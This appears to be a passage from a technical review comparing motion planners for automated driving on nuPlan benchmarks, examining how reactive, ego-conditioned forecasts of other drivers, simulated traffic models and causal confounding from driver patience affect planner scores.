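Comparisons between complete planners are harder to interpret because the planners differ in much more than their forecasts. The scores below are for reactive traffic. The row for SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed, comes from *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, and the other rows come from the INTERACT paper.

| Planner | Forecast | Val14 | Test14-hard | Dynamic-10 | interPlan | interPlan-LC |
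|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Constant velocity | 92.12 | 75.19 | 91.50 | 41.88 | 61.55 |
| SPDM, 60 proposals | Constant velocity | 91.60 | – | – | 63.66 | – |
| DTPP | Ego-conditioned | 66.09 | 63.66 | 89.78 | 30.32 | 67.88 |
| HYPE | Ego-conditioned | 92.63 | – | 91.27 | – | – |
| BIBeR | Adjusted by a game | 89.79 | 79.57 | – | 55.59 | 81.17 |
| BIBeR-CV | Constant velocity, then a game | 92.75 | 83.00 | – | 60.05 | 84.53 |
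| INTERACT | Ego-conditioned | 93.18 | 85.28 | 94.65 | 58.29 | 89.07 |

PDM-Closed scored 1.7 points more than DTPP on Dynamic-10. Huang and colleagues report collisions in three of the 200 scenes for PDM-Closed and five for DTPP. DTPP does much worse on Val14, perhaps because its training left out the static scene types that Val14 includes.

INTERACT leads PDM-Closed by 27.5 points on lane changes, but most of that lead has little to do with prediction, because PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. With constant-velocity forecasts, INTERACT would still lead by 23.7 points. Its lead on Test14-hard is also partly due to the choice of scenes, since the set consists of those that PDM-Closed handled worst.

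SPDM shows how much a planner can gain from better proposals alone. It keeps PDM-Closed's constant-velocity forecasts but adds proposed trajectories into neighbouring lanes. With 60 proposals each, SPDM scored 63.66 on interPlan's 80 scenes, while PDM-Closed, whose proposals all follow its own lane, scored 42.96. SPDM also scored higher on these scenes than BIBeR-CV and INTERACT, which both use reactive forecasts.

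The 5.4-point gap between SPDM and INTERACT amounts to only four or five failed scenes, and scores can differ between papers. DTPP's interPlan score, for example, is 37.27 in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* and 30.32 in the INTERACT paper. Rankings based on a few points on this set are therefore uncertain.

BIBeR takes its candidate plans from SPDM and uses a game to adjust the forecasts of other road users. A variant, BIBeR-CV, first filters the plans against constant-velocity forecasts. The filter raised the score by 2 to 4.5 points on all five sets where both versions have results. It helped even with lane changes, where reactions should matter most. If the filter rejects every plan that would collide with a car moving at constant velocity, none of the remaining plans depends on another driver making room. The lane-change scenes would then rarely require the forced merges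 that motivate reactive prediction.

### What planners do with perfect forecasts

Distelzweig and colleagues also gave several planners perfect forecasts. For reactive traffic, they used the Intelligent Driver Model to calculate how the other cars would respond to the planner's actions, so DTPP received the correct reactions instead of its own estimates.

Its score fell from 68.2 to 64.0 on Val14 and from 37.3 to 25.1 on interPlan. Two other learned planners, GameFormer and DIPP, gained at most 1.4 points on Val14 and lost points on interPlan. PDM-Closed gained one point on Val14 with non-reactive traffic, where the recording supplies a perfect forecast.

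DTPP's cost function was trained on the output of its own predictor, errors included, so it may have worked less well with more accurate forecasts. With perfect forecasts, DTPP had fewer collisions on interPlan but a lower overall score. The experiment therefore shows that improving the predictor in an existing planner may not improve the driving, but it doesn't show that predicting reactions accurately is useless.

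Without any forecasts, PDM-Closed's score on Val14 fell from 92.3 to 40.3. A simple forecast therefore raised the score by 52 points, and replacing it with a perfect one added about one more.

### Dropping the reactive model

*CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that learns by trial and error and needs a model of the surrounding traffic during training. Zhang and colleagues chose a non-reactive model, which forecasts the whole period at once, because a reactive one was slow and brought no improvement they could observe.

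On Test14-random, the planner scored 94.07 after training with the non-reactive model and 91.03 after training with the reactive one. The collision part of the score fell from 99.2 to 96.9, a difference of about six of the 261 scenes. In one of these scenes, the planner predicted that pedestrians would give way, moved forward and hit them.

However, the test used only non-reactive traffic, in which no road user could give way, so a planner trained on the assumption that others would cooperate was bound to do badly. Zhang and colleagues did not report the same comparison in reactive traffic, and they still consider the reactive model more realistic. Their result does show the danger of training a planner to rely on cooperation it may not get.

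*TerraZero* (2026) presents a policy that makes no explicit forecast and learns by self-play, in which simulated vehicles controlled by the same policy share the road. *TerraTransfer* (2026) describes a similar policy trained in the same simulator. Its training used nuPlan's maps but none of its recorded trajectories, and the simulator placed the vehicles and chose their destinations.

TerraZero scored 94.19 on Val14 and 70.87 on interPlan, more than any planner in the table above. On the full interPlan set of 335 scenes, INTERACT scored higher, with 79.11 to TerraZero's 71.31. Because the other vehicles respond during training, TerraZero's policy can learn which actions work without having to predict reactions to every candidate plan while driving. Most of the computation moves into training, as with the merging policy that Saxena and colleagues trained. But the simulated vehicles respond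 as the policy itself would, and human drivers may respond differently.

### How much interaction a test contains

In ordinary driving, another driver's response rarely decides whether a plan succeeds. Suppose conditioning adds 4.36 points in scenes where it does and nothing elsewhere. If those scenes make up one in 20, the average score rises by only about 0.2 points. A large test set of ordinary scenes could therefore show almost no benefit even if conditioning made a real difference in merges. Test sets of difficult merges avoid this problem, but existing ones are so small that a few scenes can change the result.

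Test results also depend on how the simulated drivers behave. If the ego vehicle edges towards the next lane, a human driver there might make room, but a car that follows the Intelligent Driver Model does not respond until the ego vehicle is in front of it. A predictor trained on human drivers may forecast cooperation that the simulator cannot produce. Once the ego vehicle has moved in, the simulated driver always brakes according to the model's formula, whereas a human driver might be distracted or refuse to yield. The test can therefore penalise a planner for expecting early cooperation and reward it for cutting in.

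Peng and colleagues replaced these cars with learned agents in nuPlan-R. The table compares PDM-Closed with PlanTF and Diffusion-Planner, two planners that imitate human drivers, and with a vehicle that repeats the recorded human drive.

| Planner | Test14-hard, standard traffic | Test14-hard, learned traffic | Test14-random, standard traffic | Test14-random, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
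| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| PlanTF | 60.3 | 73.4 | 78.9 | 85.0 |
| Recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 | 75.9 | 94.3 |

On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed fell from first to last among the three planners. On Test14-random, it stayed ahead, but its lead over Diffusion-Planner shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners benefit from the simple behaviour of the standard traffic.

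The new traffic may in turn favour imitation, because nuPlan-R lets only some agents react and replays the rest. A planner that stays close to the human driver's path will fit in better with the replayed agents. This would also help explain why the recorded drive scores so much higher there.

The ranking of planners also depends on the measure. On Test14-hard with learned traffic, PDM-Closed avoided major failures in 80.9 per cent of scenes and PlanTF in 79.4 per cent. But PlanTF did reasonably well on every main criterion in 67.3 per cent of scenes, compared with 46.7 per cent for PDM-Closed.

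Peng and colleagues did not test DTPP, BIBeR or INTERACT. Their results show that the choice of simulated drivers can reverse a ranking, but they don't show whether more realistic traffic would help or hurt reactive forecasts. Repeating INTERACT's comparison of forecasts in nuPlan-R would help answer that.

### Reactions that nobody recorded

Because a recording contains only one ego trajectory per scene, developers have no correct answer against which to train or test most ego-conditioned forecasts.

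DTPP avoids the problem by training on the prediction error for only the branch closest to the recorded ego trajectory. If the tree has 30 branches, training excludes the errors for the other 29, although the planner later relies on those forecasts too.

TPP's training also uses altered versions of the recorded ego trajectory. The other cars might have responded differently to these, but their original motion remains the target because no better target is available. This can teach the predictor that drivers ignore small changes in the ego plan. A further penalty on forecasts in which another car hits the ego vehicle can teach it that drivers get out of the way of any plan, including a reckless one.

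Human judgement offers a partial check on predicted reactions. The model in *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates video of how traffic would develop if the ego vehicle took a given action. Recordings don't show how traffic would have responded to actions the ego vehicle didn't take, so Wang and colleagues asked people to compare the model's videos with those of five other models, without saying which model made each video. In 623 comparisons, people preferred ReactDrive's reactions 96.0 per cent of the time.

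This shows that the reactions looked more plausible than the other models', but not that real drivers would behave that way. Participants also preferred ReactDrive's picture quality in 91.8 per cent of comparisons, which may have influenced how they judged the reactions.

### Observing that a driver yields

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes the planning question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" A model trained on recordings predicts what agent B usually did when the ego driver took action X. This gives a different answer if the ego driver chose X because of something about B.

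Suppose half of all drivers are patient and half are impatient. If a car merges ahead of them, 90 per cent of patient drivers make room, but only 20 per cent of impatient ones do. Human drivers can often tell the two apart from cues that the recordings do not contain, such as a wave, so they merge ahead of 80 per cent of patient drivers and 10 per cent of impatient ones.

Let x be the merge, y the event that the other driver makes room, and u that driver's patience. The recordings give

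p(y | x) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u | x).

In 89 per cent of the recorded merges, the other driver was patient, so the result is 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.2 ≈ 82 per cent. An automated vehicle that cannot recognise patience, and merges regardless, will encounter both types equally often. Its chance is

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55 per cent.

The notation do(x) means that the vehicle merges regardless of u, which statisticians call an intervention. A planner that used the first figure would expect the other driver to refuse in 18 per cent of merges, when the true rate is 45 per cent. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka's *Interventional Behavior Prediction* warns against this kind of overconfidence.

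A predictor that receives the whole plan at once can make the planner even more overconfident, as in the earlier example where a later merge raised the predicted chance that there would be room from 30 to 79 per cent.

DTPP's mask and INTERACT's step-by-step forecasts prevent this by keeping later ego motion out of earlier predictions. Neither method removes the error that comes from patience, because the human driver noticed the cue before starting to merge. If sensors could record the cue, the predictor could estimate p(y | x, u) directly, and the two formulas would give the same answer for each driver.

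BIBeR, by Distelzweig and colleagues, includes a confidence check that makes the planner rely less on predicted reactions when they do not occur. Suppose the confidence in the game's forecast is 50 per cent and the assumed typical error is 1 metre. If a car follows the original forecast exactly and ends up 1 metre from the position the game predicted, the confidence falls to 38 per cent. Ten such observations in a row would reduce it to less than 1 per cent.

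Experiments on the road could supply some of the missing data. For example, an automated vehicle could delay a random half of its lane changes by half a second. Because the choice would not depend on the other driver's patience, any average difference in how drivers responded would be an effect of the delay. But only small, safe variations would be acceptable, so these experiments would provide little data on how drivers respond when a vehicle forces its way into a gap that is too short.
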